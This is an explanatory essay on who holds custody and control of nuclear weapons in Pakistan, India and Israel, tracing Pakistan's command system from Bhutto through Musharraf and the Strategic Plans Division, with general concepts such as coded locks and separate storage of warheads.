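# Who Holds the Bomb: Civilian and Military Custody of Nuclear Weapons in Pakistan, India and Israel

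## What custody of a nuclear weapon means

Each of the nine states that possess nuclear weapons has had to decide who looks after the warheads in peacetime, and Pakistan, India and Israel made different choices. In Pakistan the army guards the warheads, under a governing body that the prime minister chairs. India left its warheads with civilian scientists and gave the missiles and aircraft to the armed forces. Israel handed its weapons project to a secret civilian agency. All three are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognises as nuclear weapon states only those that exploded a device before 1967 (Born, Gill and Hänggi, *Governing the Bomb*, 2010).

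Custody is the physical possession and guarding of a weapon or its parts. It is part of command and control, which *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (Arceneaux, 2015) defines as the management, deployment and potential release of nuclear weapons. Custody does not necessarily include the right to fire a weapon, which can belong to a prime minister who never handles one.

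### Five powers over one weapon

People who ask who "controls" a bomb usually conflate five powers that different people can hold. In a hypothetical small republic with a single nuclear missile, a civilian physicist has custody of the warhead because she directs the government laboratory where it is stored and has the only key to the vault. The missile and its truck are in a shed two hundred kilometres away, where an artillery colonel has custody of the launcher. A general in the capital has operational command, which means he directs the units that would move, ready and launch the missile. The prime minister has use authority, the legal or actual power to order that the weapon be fired. The president appoints the physicist, the colonel and the general, and can dismiss any of them.

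Each of these people can start or block something different. The prime minister can lawfully order a launch, but it won't happen if the physicist refuses to open the vault. The physicist has no missile to fire, but she can block everyone else. The general and the colonel together hold everything except the part that explodes. The president handles no hardware and has no place in the chain that carries a launch order. But a president who wanted the bomb for himself could spend six months replacing the physicist and the general with friends, and would then have in practice the control that the constitution gave the prime minister. This power to appoint is easy to overlook because it works slowly.

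If the physicist delivers the warhead during a border crisis and the colonel's crew bolts it to the missile, the prime minister is still the only person who may legally order a launch. But the colonel now has everything a launch requires. Zia Mian writes in *Commanding and Controlling Nuclear Weapons* that the unit that holds and fires the weapon should be one that "cannot (as opposed to may not)" use it without approval from above. Meeting that standard takes a physical obstacle, such as a lock or a missing part, because a rule only forbids use.

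Of the five powers, custody of the launcher reveals least about a country. India, Pakistan and Israel all fly fighter aircraft that can carry either ordinary or nuclear bombs, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. Air forces need those aircraft every day for other work, so nobody seriously proposes giving them to scientists, and the argument is about who should hold the warhead.

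The United States at first divided custody this way. From 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, held the bombs, and the air force held the planes that would carry them. During the 1950s Presidents Truman and Eisenhower transferred weapons to the armed forces, which held most of the stockpile by the end of the decade.

### Always and never

Leaders want their nuclear weapons to work whenever they order their use and never to go off otherwise. Arceneaux calls this the always/never dilemma and treats it as the basic tension in command and control.

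An enemy can defeat the "always" half by destroying the weapons before anyone uses them, which strategists call preemption, or by killing the leaders and wrecking their command posts, which they call decapitation. Either attack leaves the country unable to use its weapons, and an enemy who expects such an attack to succeed has a reason to try it.

The "never" half can fail by accident, through careless handling or a faulty design. Mian quotes General Lee Butler, a former commander of US strategic nuclear forces, on bombers that crashed in exercises and missiles that exploded in their silos through human error. The "never" half can also fail through unauthorised use, which Arceneaux divides into two kinds. In one, an officer or faction subverts the chain of command for its own ends. In the other, a field commander fires to avoid imminent defeat. The second is probably the harder problem, because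 the commander may be entirely loyal, with nothing in his record to identify him as a risk.

Measures that keep nuclear weapons usable after an attack often conflict with those that prevent theft or wrongful use. To protect against decapitation, the United States bought early-warning systems, alternative command centres and hardened communications, and Mian puts the cost of strategic command, control and communications at almost 200 billion dollars. A poorer state can more cheaply ensure that an attack on the capital does not disarm the country by giving more officers the ability and authority to fire in advance, but each additional officer is another person who might fire wrongly. Conversely, a government that locks all its warheads in one vault makes them hard to steal but gives an enemy a single target.

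Some precautions make a warhead safer without slowing anyone down. Explosives that resist fire and impact reduce the danger in a plane crash. Careful selection of the people around the warhead also helps, though the American record suggests there are many problems to screen for. Each year between 1975 and 1990, by Mian's figures, the United States disqualified 3 to 5 per cent of the military personnel it had already cleared for nuclear work, for reasons that included drink, drugs, serious crime and negligence.

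Mian defines positive control as the assurance that weapons will fire when the proper authority orders it, and negative control as the assurance that they cannot fire without that authority. Positive control depends on the warning system, the judgement of what a warning means, the command post, the communications and the armed unit all working in sequence. Money spent on that sequence shortens the time between an order and a launch, or at least makes sure the order arrives. Most ways of strengthening negative control add a step that valid orders must also pass, such as receiving a code, getting a second officer's agreement or fetching a warhead. Arceneaux warns that writers have used "positive" and "negative" control in several senses, so the terms may mean something different elsewhere.

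The other pair of terms, assertive and delegative control, describes where in the hierarchy the ability to fire lies. Under assertive control, nobody below the central leaders can fire without their action. Under delegative control, lower commanders have the means, and sometimes also the permission, to fire on their own judgement. An officer with a complete, unlocked weapon and strict orders not to touch it has the means without the permission, which is already some way towards delegative control. A launch takes longer under assertive control because a report must go up to the leaders and an order must come back down. Delegation can reduce that delay to the time one commander needs to decide.

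Arceneaux cautions against equating assertive control with civilian control, because the literature tends to assume that civilians do the asserting, while soldiers ruled Pakistan for much of its nuclear history. A military dictator who distrusts his colonels may keep tighter control than any elected cabinet. A state can also move along the scale. Mian describes a country that hides its mobile missiles in a crisis by scattering them and cutting their radio contact, and so may have to give junior officers real independence. He adds that planners tend to neglect how the centre regains control after the crisis.

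### Storage, locks and time

A warhead cannot produce a nuclear explosion without its core, or pit, a piece of fissile metal (plutonium or highly enriched uranium). A weapon is de-mated when its keepers store the warhead, or the core alone, apart from the missile or aircraft that would carry it.

In the most cautious arrangement, three keepers hold the core, the rest of the warhead and the missile in three separate places. After an order to prepare the weapon, each keeper has to receive a message and confirm that it is genuine. A convoy carries the core to the rest of the warhead, where technicians insert it and test the assembly. Another convoy takes the complete warhead to the missile, and a crew joins the two. Only then can anyone launch. This must take hours and could take days, and an enemy may see the convoys or attack them. But the separation prevents any single keeper from firing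 the weapon, and a thief who takes one piece cannot produce a nuclear explosion with it alone. If the core is already in the warhead, the first convoy and the assembly are unnecessary. If the warhead is also on the missile, only the order and the launch drill remain, and these take minutes.

Most of the world's usable warheads are in storage. Kristensen and Korda estimate that military stockpiles held about 9,745 warheads in January 2026, of which about 4,012 were on missiles or with aircraft. Nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert belonged to Russia and the United States.

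A permissive action link is a lock that prevents a warhead from being armed without the right code. It lets a government deploy complete weapons while withholding the ability to use them, and it adds only the time needed to send, check and enter the code. But if an attack kills or cuts off the people who hold the codes, the crew can't arm the weapon. Giving the codes to more people reduces that risk but makes unauthorized use easier. De-mating, which means storing warheads apart from their delivery systems, causes a delay even when communications work.

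Arceneaux counts separate storage, coded locks and detailed standing procedures as signs of assertive control. Mian's evidence suggests that the procedures are the weakest of these, since they are easier to get round than a separately stored core. In the American air-defence network SAGE, officials found that they could not specify every contingency in advance, and operators soon developed unwritten ways round the rules. Outsiders would see such short cuts only in a crisis or a war.

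### The three states and their arsenals

Governments keep the exact number of their weapons secret (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), so every total is an estimate. The usual figures come from SIPRI and the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation in Washington. The two sets of figures agree closely, but the same small group of researchers produces both, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

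Pakistan is a parliamentary republic in which the army has repeatedly overthrown elected governments, most recently in October 1999. Pakistan first exploded nuclear devices in 1998, under Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it had about 170 warheads in January 2026, roughly the same as a year earlier, though they expect the stockpile to grow.

India is a federal parliamentary democracy, and Arceneaux records no attempted coup there since independence in 1947. It exploded its first nuclear device in 1974 and called the test peaceful. Arceneaux distinguishes a device, which proves only that the explosion works, from a weapon, which is smaller, more rugged and deliverable by missile or aircraft. India tested again in 1998 and then openly built an arsenal. SIPRI and the Federation both estimate about 190 warheads in 2026. The Federation's total includes 30 for missiles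 still in production, according to Telangana Today's *India's nuclear arsenal estimated at 190 warheads* (2026). Analysts long assumed that India kept all its warheads apart from their launchers. SIPRI's 2026 table lists 12 as deployed, according to The Wire's *India deploys 12 nuclear warheads mounted on missiles during peacetime*, but the institute itself says only that India "may" now occasionally keep some warheads with their launchers.

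Israel is a parliamentary democracy with no history of military rule. It has never announced a nuclear test, and it follows a policy of opacity, neither confirming nor denying that it has nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) cites a Russian institute's estimate that Israel built its first weapons in 1967–1968, and a claim that it already had two bombs when the Six-Day War began in June 1967. A November 2026 study, described in The National's *Ageing reactor, six submarines and 50 missiles* (2026), puts the current arsenal at about 90 warheads, an estimate unchanged since 2021. The researchers think Israel keeps the warheads disassembled in underground facilities, away from the air bases.

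That estimate of 90 weapons is uncertain. Israel may have 800 to 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, enough in theory for 160 to 250 weapons. According to Israel National News' *Study*, the researchers don't calculate the size of the arsenal from plutonium alone because they believe that Israel holds some of it in reserve and that the number of missiles and aircraft also limits the arsenal. Two years earlier, Kristensen and Korda's *Israeli nuclear forces* had placed 90 at the low end of a range that some analysts extended to 300.

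### How much outsiders can know

The evidence on custody is more uneven than the evidence on numbers. Pakistan's statutes and official gazettes specify who sits on which body and who appoints whom. They are good evidence of legal powers but poor evidence of how much real power civilian leaders have over the armed forces. After the 1998 tests, Pakistan announced that the prime minister would have the final authority to use nuclear weapons and that the chairman of the joint chiefs of staff would be the force's strategic commander. The first strategic commander was General Pervez Musharraf, who overthrew the prime minister the following year.

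India has published less law but more explanation. Arceneaux judged in 2015 that it had been more open about its nuclear policy and procedures than Pakistan or North Korea. The main official text is a short cabinet statement of January 2003, which provides for alternate chains of command without naming the alternates. Much of the other information comes from retired officers, officials and scientists, who know a great deal but often have their own past roles to defend.

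Public evidence is thinnest for Israel. Kristensen and Korda (2022) attribute this to official silence and the treatment of Mordechai Vanunu, a former nuclear technician who described the programme to the *Sunday Times* in 1986. Israeli agents kidnapped him and he spent 18 years in prison, and people with knowledge of the programme have been reluctant to talk since. Most of what is public about who kept Israel's weapons comes from one historian, Avner Cohen, who used archives and interviews with participants, many conducted decades after the events. Few others have been in a position to check his work. Cohen wrote the Israeli chapter of Born and colleagues' book, and SIPRI still refers its readers to that chapter.

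## How Pakistan's army took control of the bomb, 1972 to 1999

Civilians started Pakistan's weapons programme, and a civilian prime minister ran it for its first five years. Army headquarters took over the records and the coordination only in 1993, while a civilian government was in office. Most of what outsiders know about the steps in between comes from two former army officers. *Pakistan* (2012), by the retired brigadier Feroz Hassan Khan, is a history of the programme through successive changes of government. Salik helped to design the command system that he describes in his doctoral thesis, *Nuclear Learning in Pakistan since 1998* (2015). Both men think the army has looked after the weapons well, which may have influenced the parts of their accounts that favour it.

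### Bhutto's programme, 1972 to 1977

Pakistan's generals at first rejected the bomb. General Ayub Khan, the military president of the 1960s, refused when scientists, diplomats and his foreign minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, proposed building one. He feared that it would damage the alliance with the United States and thought conventional forces were the best deterrent. Bhutto came to power in December 1971, after the army had surrendered at Dhaka and Pakistan had lost its eastern half. On 20 January 1972 he called the country's scientists to a meeting in Multan and replaced the head of the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission with a friend, Munir Ahmad Khan. After India's nuclear test in May 1974, Bhutto turned a slow effort into a crash programme.

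Bhutto supervised the work through a committee of ministers, officials and scientists, which he left unnamed to keep it secret. Major General Imtiaz Ali coordinated the committee, but he did so as the prime minister's military secretary. The committee's dates are uncertain. According to Rehman's *Nuclear Command and Control Systems*, Bhutto abolished it after the Indian test, but in Feroz Khan's account it outlasted him.

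The army's leaders had no part in the decisions. Feroz Khan writes that Bhutto kept them out to preserve civilian control of national security. But Bhutto still needed the army's resources. Army engineers worked on the enrichment laboratories, ordnance factories provided space for centrifuges, and officers at headquarters helped choose sites for future tests. So by 1977 the army knew what the project was for, although it had seen no blueprints.

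Bhutto also divided the scientists. In the summer of 1976 he took the centrifuge project, which was to enrich uranium for bombs, away from the Commission and gave it to Abdul Qadeer (A.Q.) Khan, who had come back from the Netherlands to run it. Bhutto promised him open-ended funds and direct access to the prime minister, which only the Commission's chairman had had until then. The rivalry between Khan and the chairman was manageable as long as both reported to one powerful leader.

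### Zia's personal control, 1977 to 1988

General Zia-ul-Haq, the army chief, overthrew Bhutto in July 1977 and took over the nuclear programme, which had laboratories, files and people but no weapon yet. He moved responsibility for nuclear matters from the prime minister's office to that of his own chief of staff, General Khalid Mahmood Arif, and removed Imtiaz Ali from nuclear work. He kept the senior civil servants, most importantly the defence secretary, Ghulam Ishaq Khan, who chaired a supervisory board. Arif later told Feroz Khan that the board's other members were two finance officials and three scientists, including the heads of the two rival organisations, which means that all six members were civilians.

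Zia did give the army one share of custody in the strict sense. Alarmed by reports in late 1979 that the United States was considering a preventive strike, he ordered the army to defend the Karachi power reactor and the centrifuge plant at Kahuta, where scientists were making the material for the cores.

But the army as an institution did not run the programme. General Mirza Aslam Beg became vice chief of the army in March 1987, but Feroz Khan reports that he was not privy to the programme's details until he succeeded Zia as army chief. If army headquarters had been in charge, its second most senior officer would surely have known them. Khan later wrote more simply, in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2019), that the command system has been effectively under military direction ever since Bhutto fell. That is true in the sense that a general was at the top, but Khan's earlier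 and more detailed account shows that general working mainly through civilians.

### President, army chief and prime minister

Zia died in a plane crash on 17 August 1988, along with much of the military leadership. By then Pakistan had enough fissile material to assemble a few nuclear devices at short notice. Beg could have declared martial law, but he followed the constitution, under which the chairman of the Senate, Ghulam Ishaq Khan, became acting president. Ishaq Khan had overseen the nuclear programme for Zia.

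A civilian therefore had the final say again, and this led to a larger role for the army. Zia had been both president and army chief. General Pervez Musharraf, who became army chief ten years later, wrote in his memoir that the new president brought the army chief "into the loop" because the president was a civilian. From then on the army chief managed nuclear development on the president's behalf.

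The elected prime minister ranked third, behind the army chief and the president, in what Pakistanis called the troika. Benazir Bhutto, Zulfikar's daughter, won a plurality in November 1988, and Beg invited her to discuss the terms on which she would take office. He asked her to back Ghulam Ishaq Khan for president, keep Zia's foreign minister, take no revenge on Zia's family for her father's execution and stay out of the armed forces' internal affairs. She agreed. The constitution's eighth amendment also let the president dismiss the prime minister and parliament, which presidents did four times between 1988 and 1996.

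### What Benazir Bhutto was told

Benazir Bhutto said that the president and the army did not trust her and never kept her fully informed on nuclear matters. Beg denied this in an interview with Feroz Khan. He said that Munir Ahmad Khan and A.Q. Khan had both given her a detailed briefing soon after she took office. He also said that the troika had together adopted a policy of nuclear restraint in 1989, and that her consent had been the most important. Under the policy, Pakistan stopped producing weapons-grade uranium and was not to make existing stocks into cores, test a device or pass the technology to anyone else.

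Beg has some support on this point. Salik, who elsewhere dismisses Beg's claim that the troika amounted to a nuclear command authority, confirms that the prime minister took part in the early 1989 decision to freeze enrichment. She also publicly defended the restraint policy before the US Congress that June.

On the same visit to Washington she accepted a detailed briefing on Pakistan's programme from William Webster, the director of the CIA. Feroz Khan writes that the president and the army chief took this as proof that she distrusted Pakistan's own system, and that they hid classified details from her afterwards. The two accounts may therefore conflict less than they seem to, since she could have had a full briefing in her first weeks and little access to information a year later. She may also have gone to the CIA because she already suspected that her own officials were leaving things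 out. Both witnesses had reasons to distort what they said, since Beg was answering an accusation and Bhutto could be blamed for less if she had known little.

The dispute matters less for the question of control than it seems. Even in Beg's version, Benazir Bhutto received briefings and gave her consent, while Ghulam Ishaq Khan approved the spending and had the last word, and the army chief coordinated the work. In his 2019 account, Feroz Khan describes Bhutto's control over nuclear policy in these years, and that of her rival and successor Nawaz Sharif, as "nominal".

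The president and the army chief did not control everything. Experiments on weapon designs continued well into the 1990s, and the two scientific organisations competed harder than before. A.Q. Khan now had three leaders to play off against one another, and he used the gaps in their control to run his own secret trade in nuclear technology, which became public only in 2004.

### The records go to army headquarters, 1993

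In April 1993, during a power struggle with Prime Minister Sharif, President Ghulam Ishaq Khan dismissed the government. The Supreme Court restored it in May, and in July the army chief, General Abdul Waheed, pressed both men to resign. The interim prime minister was a former World Bank vice-president who had been living in Washington. According to Feroz Khan, the outgoing president did not trust the interim government with the nuclear programme, so he gave Waheed responsibility for it and all its documents. Waheed passed the documents to a major general at army headquarters, where the Combat Development Directorate, a planning branch, coordinated nuclear matters until December 1998.

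The army as an institution first held the programme's records when a civilian president gave them to the general rather than to his own constitutional successor. This happened without a coup, as one civilian government gave way to another.

In July 1993 the army received the records of the nuclear program and responsibility for it. Feroz Khan does not describe any transfer of warheads or cores, and the army still had no legal right to interfere with the scientists, who could go straight to the president or prime minister. Physical custody was probably still divided, with the material inside the laboratories and soldiers outside. But whoever held the records and allocated the resources could decide the remaining questions of control.

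Benazir Bhutto returned to office in October 1993 with the legal authority of a chief executive and a president from her own party, but she preferred not to challenge the officers, officials and scientists who were running the programme. Sharif returned in 1997 with an overwhelming majority. He amended the constitution so that no president could dismiss him, forced out a president and a chief justice, and in October 1998 made the army chief, General Jehangir Karamat, resign. Feroz Khan considers him the strongest prime minister since Zulfikar Ali Bhutto. Sharif took the large decisions, including the order to test in May 1998, which followed several meetings of a cabinet defence committee that he chaired. But army headquarters continued to coordinate the programme under both prime ministers.

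### Building a command system after the tests

Until May 1998 Pakistan had almost no system for commanding nuclear weapons in a war. Lavoy (2007) writes in *Pakistan's Nuclear Posture* that the weapons had no place in military plans and that command over them was "only vaguely defined and loosely organized". The main reason was that Pakistan officially had no such weapons and insisted its programme was peaceful, so it could hardly announce who would order a launch. Rehman adds that the vagueness was deliberate, to protect against a pre-emptive strike.

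The United States also preferred ambiguity. At a meeting in June 1996, President Clinton's senior security officials listed "preserving nuclear ambiguity" among their aims for India and Pakistan, and named nuclear tests and the deployment of missiles as the two red lines. The Clinton Library released the meeting's conclusions in *Pakistan 2000* (2026).

In Salik's view, denial softened foreign sanctions but also prevented discussion inside Pakistan, even within the army. The heads of the Combat Development Directorate and a few chosen officers briefed the army chief, and field commanders knew nothing. In February 1998 the general in charge of a small study cell at army headquarters learned from Salik, to his disbelief, that no working command system existed. He asked Salik to write a paper proposing one. Salik studied the American, British and French systems, concluded that Pakistan could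 copy none of them, and sketched a cheaper structure.

The paper was still circulating at headquarters when India tested on 11 and 13 May. Pakistan tested on 28 and 30 May, and on 30 May the army's operations directorate brought Salik into a small group to draft a nuclear doctrine and a command structure. The army chief soon chose Major General Khalid Kidwai to head the future secretariat. In February 1999 Musharraf, whom Sharif had appointed to replace Karamat, approved the outline and told Kidwai to start work, although the government had not yet agreed to it.

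The new office was the Strategic Plans Division, the military-run secretariat that manages and guards the arsenal. Feroz Khan dates it to December 1998, and Salik says its core staff started in March 1999. The division took over the nuclear work of the Combat Development Directorate, the air force and the navy.

In April 1999 the army presented the whole plan to Sharif at its headquarters. A National Command Authority under the prime minister would bring together senior ministers, the service chiefs and the heads of the scientific organisations. Feroz Khan says that Sharif agreed in principle but sent the plan to his foreign minister for study, because he feared it would give the military an overarching role in national security. Salik remembers no serious objections, only a request for more time. Both agree that formal approval did not come in the next six months, and the officers went on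 working without it.

### Kargil and the missile claim

By then a war had begun. Armed men had crossed the Line of Control, which divides the Indian and Pakistani parts of Kashmir, and seized high ground near Kargil on the Indian side. Pakistani officials called them independent Kashmiri militants, but they were Pakistani soldiers, as the Clinton Library notes in its summary of the conflict.

In a memorandum of 8 June 1999, included in the Clinton Library's *Kashmir* (2026), a CIA analyst suggested that Pakistan might have concluded from a 1990 crisis with India that it could widen a conflict freely. By this reasoning, the United States would step in at any clear sign that Islamabad was readying nuclear weapons. The analyst warned that India might also detect such signs and strike first.

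Sharif flew to Washington to ask for help in ending the war and met Clinton on 4 July. Bruce Riedel, a member of the National Security Council staff, was the only other person present for part of the talks, which he described in an essay later republished as *American diplomacy and the 1999 Kargil Summit at Blair House* (2010). In his account, which the newspaper Dawn reported in May 2002, Clinton asked Sharif whether he knew that his own military was preparing its missiles, and reminded him of the Cuban crisis of 1962. Clinton began to say what would happen if even one bomb fell, and Sharif finished the sentence by saying that it would be a catastrophe. According to NDTV's *Pakistan was preparing to deploy nuclear weapons against India during Kargil war*, Riedel said in 2015 that a secret CIA brief on the morning of the talks had told the president that Pakistan was preparing nuclear weapons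 for deployment and possible use. Riedel said the intelligence was "very compelling".

Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, gives a similar account in Khaleej Times' *Back from nuclear brink* and is the source for Sharif's reaction. He writes that Sharif was "genuinely surprised" and did not know everything his high command was doing or fully control it.

Musharraf rejected the story in his 2006 memoir, writing that Pakistan's nuclear capability was not yet operational in 1999 and that talk of preparing nuclear strikes was preposterous. His denial alone is weak evidence, because he was the commander accused, but the state of the command system supports it. The secretariat was a few months old and had no formal standing. Still, a missile unit can load its trucks without a finished doctrine, and moving missiles takes much less than being able to fire a nuclear warhead.

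The American evidence comes from fewer sources than the many retellings suggest. Only Riedel was in the room with the two leaders, so Talbott's version of that exchange must be second-hand. The historian Srinath Raghavan, in an extract on ThePrint, dates the intelligence to 3 July and relies on Talbott for the mood in Washington. The papers in the Clinton Library's file date from June, before the reported preparations, and the brief of 4 July is not among them. Riedel's essay does not explain how the Americans knew or what the preparations were. John Pike, an outside analyst whom Dawn consulted, guessed that the Americans could have spotted missile trucks leaving their base at Sargodha. The claim was also useful to Clinton that day, because he was pressing Sharif to withdraw. According to Outlook India's *Excerpts*, he had a press statement ready that would blame Pakistan alone for the crisis.

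It is reasonably safe to conclude that American intelligence reported preparations of some kind and that Clinton confronted Sharif with the report. It is not known whether anyone took a warhead out of storage or, if so, on whose order. The movements could have been a precaution against an Indian attack, or a signal to Washington of the kind the CIA analyst had described in June.

Sharif's surprise is the detail that bears on civilian control, but he had a reason to feign it. *N missiles had been readied for launch Kargil crisis*, Dawn's article on a book, reports that Riedel told the book's author Sharif wanted a way out of Kargil "with some cover", and a prime minister in that position gains by seeming not to have known. If the surprise was real, though, it is evidence against Sharif's control whether or not the intelligence was right, because the man with final authority over the weapons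 had to hear about their condition from a foreign president and could not contradict him.

### The coup of October 1999

Sharif agreed to restore the Line of Control, and the fighting ended that month. His relations with the army did not recover, and in October Musharraf overthrew him.

Feroz Khan writes that Musharraf's takeover had no effect on the running of the nuclear programme. When Zia took power in 1977, he had to move the files out of the prime minister's office and find out which scientists he could trust. Musharraf did not have to move the files, because the army had held them for six years. Kidwai's staff, which Musharraf himself had set to work, was already planning the command of a force with tested warheads, missiles and aircraft. The change of government gave the army legal authority over the laboratories, the one thing it still lacked. The plan had been before Sharif for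 approval since April. It now needed only the consent of Musharraf's own government, which approved it in February 2000.

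## Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division, 2000 to 2025

Musharraf's government approved the command system on 2 February 2000, about nine months late. *National Command Authority*, a Federation of American Scientists web page of March 2000, says he had promised in April 1999 that it would be ready within a month. The page also repeats, without a source, a rumour that the civilian leaders' refusal to confide in the army about nuclear control helped to bring on the coup. But Sharif could have hidden little from the army, because its headquarters already held the files.

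### Two committees and a secretariat

The state news agency announced the command-and-control system on 3 February, and the Acronym Institute's *Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Command-and-Control Mechanism* (2000) reproduces the text. The system created the National Command Authority, with two committees and a secretariat.

The Employment Control Committee decides on the deployment and use of the weapons. The head of government chairs it, and the foreign minister is deputy chairman. The other members are the defence and interior ministers, the chairman of the joint chiefs of staff, the chiefs of the army, navy and air force, and the director general of the Strategic Plans Division, who acts as secretary. The head of government also chairs the Development Control Committee, which oversees the building of weapons. Its deputy chairman is the chairman of the joint chiefs, and it has scientists instead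 of ministers.

Officers therefore held five of the nine seats on the more important committee. In practice the balance was more lopsided, because Musharraf was head of the government, chairman of the joint chiefs and army chief at the same time. He filled at least three of the nine seats, and he was both chairman and deputy chairman of the development committee. Since there was no civilian chairman in 2000, the system's designers did not have to consider how a general would behave towards one.

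The secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, is part of the Joint Services Headquarters and answers to the chairman of the joint chiefs. Feroz Khan, who served in the division before he moved to the United States, wrote in 2019 that a three-star army general heads it, with a staff of more than 100 officers from the three services. The division plans operations, oversees weapons development, stores the warheads, manages the budgets and advises the diplomats. It also directs the civilian uses of nuclear technology in energy, farming and medicine. Khan knows of no equivalent in any other nuclear-armed state.

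Below the division, the army, navy and air force each have a strategic forces command, made up of the units that would deliver the weapons. The services train these units and maintain their equipment. In his 2012 history, Khan wrote that the National Command Authority has operational command of the units, but in 2019 he named the chairman of the joint chiefs instead. Both could be right if the chairman acts on the Authority's behalf. But the prime minister heads the Authority and the chairman is a military officer, and the published documents do not show which of them would prevail if they disagreed.

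### The A.Q. Khan affair and the scientists

The scientists had the most to lose from the new system, because until then they could go straight to whoever governed the country. The National Security Council, where the armed forces had a formal voice, took part in the decision to place A.Q. Khan's laboratory at Kahuta legally under military control, according to NTI, a research group in Washington. Musharraf removed Khan as the laboratory's director in 2001.

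Khan's export business, whose customers were Iran, Libya and North Korea, continued after he left his job. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December, and its disclosures implicated Khan. On 4 February 2004 he confessed on Pakistani television to passing on nuclear technology and said that he had acted without the government's authority. Musharraf pardoned him the next day but kept him under house arrest.

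Feroz Khan, who is not related to A. Q. Khan, blames the latter's proliferation on the arrangements of the 1980s and 1990s. Successive leaders had freed the laboratories from ordinary controls so that they could buy abroad in secret, offered generous money to attract suppliers, and told people only what they needed to know. Under the troika that followed, nobody supervised the whole program. In his view, the solution was a single authority with real powers over the scientists, which Musharraf's government created.

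That account suits the army. The division had been working since early 1999 to control the laboratories, yet the network went on trading for more than four years. Soldiers had also guarded Kahuta since Zia's time, and any equipment leaving the site had to pass them. A.Q. Khan withdrew his confession in 2008 and said that the army had known about a shipment to North Korea. He had good reason to spread the blame, as the generals had to contain it, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him. The evidence doesn't settle whether officers colluded or merely failed to inspect the shipments, but neither possibility supports the view that military custody was by itself a safeguard.

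The affair did settle who was in charge. In December 2007 Musharraf issued an ordinance on the National Command Authority, a decree with the force of law (full text in Business Recorder's *National Command Authority established*, 2007). It made everyone who worked for the Atomic Energy Commission, Khan's laboratory and the space agency an employee of the Authority, and it defined employees to include retirees and people on loan to other bodies or studying abroad. It also retroactively approved every order the Authority had given its staff since 2000 and barred the courts from questioning those orders.

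The scientists also lost their guaranteed seats. The ordinance names only politicians and officers as members, and the head of a laboratory may attend a meeting only by invitation. Scientists may have kept their seats on the development committee, since the ordinance let the National Command Authority form any committees it chose. Laboratory directors, whom Zulfikar Ali Bhutto would have received in person, now worked for a body whose secretary was a general.

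### How the division holds the warheads

The Strategic Plans Division has custody of Pakistan's warheads. In peacetime, Feroz Khan writes, missile crews train with their launchers in their own garrisons while the warheads stay in storage sites guarded by the division's security branch. Warheads and missiles are therefore kept apart, but both remain with the armed forces. This would prevent a rebellious missile regiment from launching a nuclear weapon on its own, but a rebellious division would need only a regiment's cooperation to launch one.

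The security branch had about 10,000 people according to reports in 2008, and more than 20,000 according to reports from the following decade. These figures come mainly from Pakistani officials, and a large number of guards is little evidence of how well they would detect a disloyal colleague.

The 2007 ordinance spelled out the National Command Authority's powers to screen and control its staff. The authority could sort them by the sensitivity of their work, subject them to "integrity and reliability assessment", and restrict their movements, communications, privacy and associations. The ordinance made them sign a declaration of secrecy and placed them outside ordinary labour law. The division's director general could order an inquiry into any suspicious conduct and, while it ran, any measures he thought national security required. Breaches of national security, which included leaking information,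 carried a maximum sentence of 25 years. Employees with grievances about their conditions of service could appeal internally and expect an answer within ninety days.

The ordinance grants these powers on paper but gives no figures on how many people the division has screened or dismissed, so it does not allow the kind of comparison Mian's numbers make possible for the United States.

Less is certain about the coded locks. Khan thinks Pakistani warheads "likely have some codes built into the warheads at assembly", and that a weapon becomes operable only after the National Command Authority authorises its use and the division releases the codes. He doubts the technology matches what the Americans and the Soviets had in the Cold War. He also thinks the division "most likely" has a rule requiring two or three people to carry out a launch. Khan may be cautious out of discretion, or because he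 does not know what has changed since he left.

The locks would stop a thief or a missile crew who got hold of a complete weapon, but not the people who hold the codes. According to Khan, those people work in the same office as the people who guard the warheads.

The separation of the weapons' parts is also a matter of degree. Khan writes that India and Pakistan keep their weapons off alert and undeployed in peacetime, and that Pakistan stores its warheads away from the launchers. He is vaguer about whether the cores are stored apart from the rest of the warhead, saying that the surest system "would be" one in which the essential components are separate. Outsiders can be fairly confident that a Pakistani missile carries no warhead on an ordinary day, but they have much less reason to think that a stored warhead lacks its core.

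### From an order to a launch

If Indian armoured divisions crossed the border in strength, the National Command Centre at the Joint Services Headquarters would receive reports from the three services, the intelligence agencies, satellites and drones. Officers there would combine them into one picture for the civilian and military leaders. Khan describes the centre in some detail. In 2012, after a test of an air-launched cruise missile, the armed forces' press office announced that a "fully automated" support system now served the centre. Outsiders cannot tell how good the system is.

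The Employment Control Committee then meets to decide whether India has gone too far. Pakistan has never published a doctrine to guide it. The nearest thing is an interview that the division's head, Khalid Kidwai, gave to two Italian scientists in early 2002, during a ten-month military standoff with India. He listed four conditions for using nuclear weapons: loss of territory, destruction of the armed forces, economic strangulation (such as a naval blockade) and internal destabilisation. Khan thinks he was deliberately imprecise. It is also telling that the general in charge of the secretariat, rather than a minister on the committee, set out these conditions publicly.

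The published texts do not make clear who gives the order to use nuclear weapons. The 2000 announcement gives control over their use to the National Command Authority, acting through a committee. The 2007 ordinance gives all the Authority's powers to its chairman, who may "delegate all or any of these powers and functions" to the director general of the division or to anyone else he thinks appropriate. Read literally, the ordinance gives one person the authority to order their use and allows him to delegate it to a general. Neither text contains a voting rule or a quorum.

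Once a decision is made, the Strategic Plans Division carries it out. Khan writes that it has a communications network separate from the one used to command conventional forces, and that it controls the movement and deployment of every nuclear unit without input from the commanders of ordinary army divisions nearby.

The remaining steps are inferred. The division would have to move warheads out of storage, technicians would have to join them to the missiles, someone would have to send the codes, and a crew of two or three would have to enter them and fire. Khan's account implies these steps, and each is plausible, but no official document describes them. The public record is therefore much more detailed on the committees than on the physical obstacles between an order and an explosion, which matter most for preventing an unauthorised launch.

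### Nasr and the limits of central control

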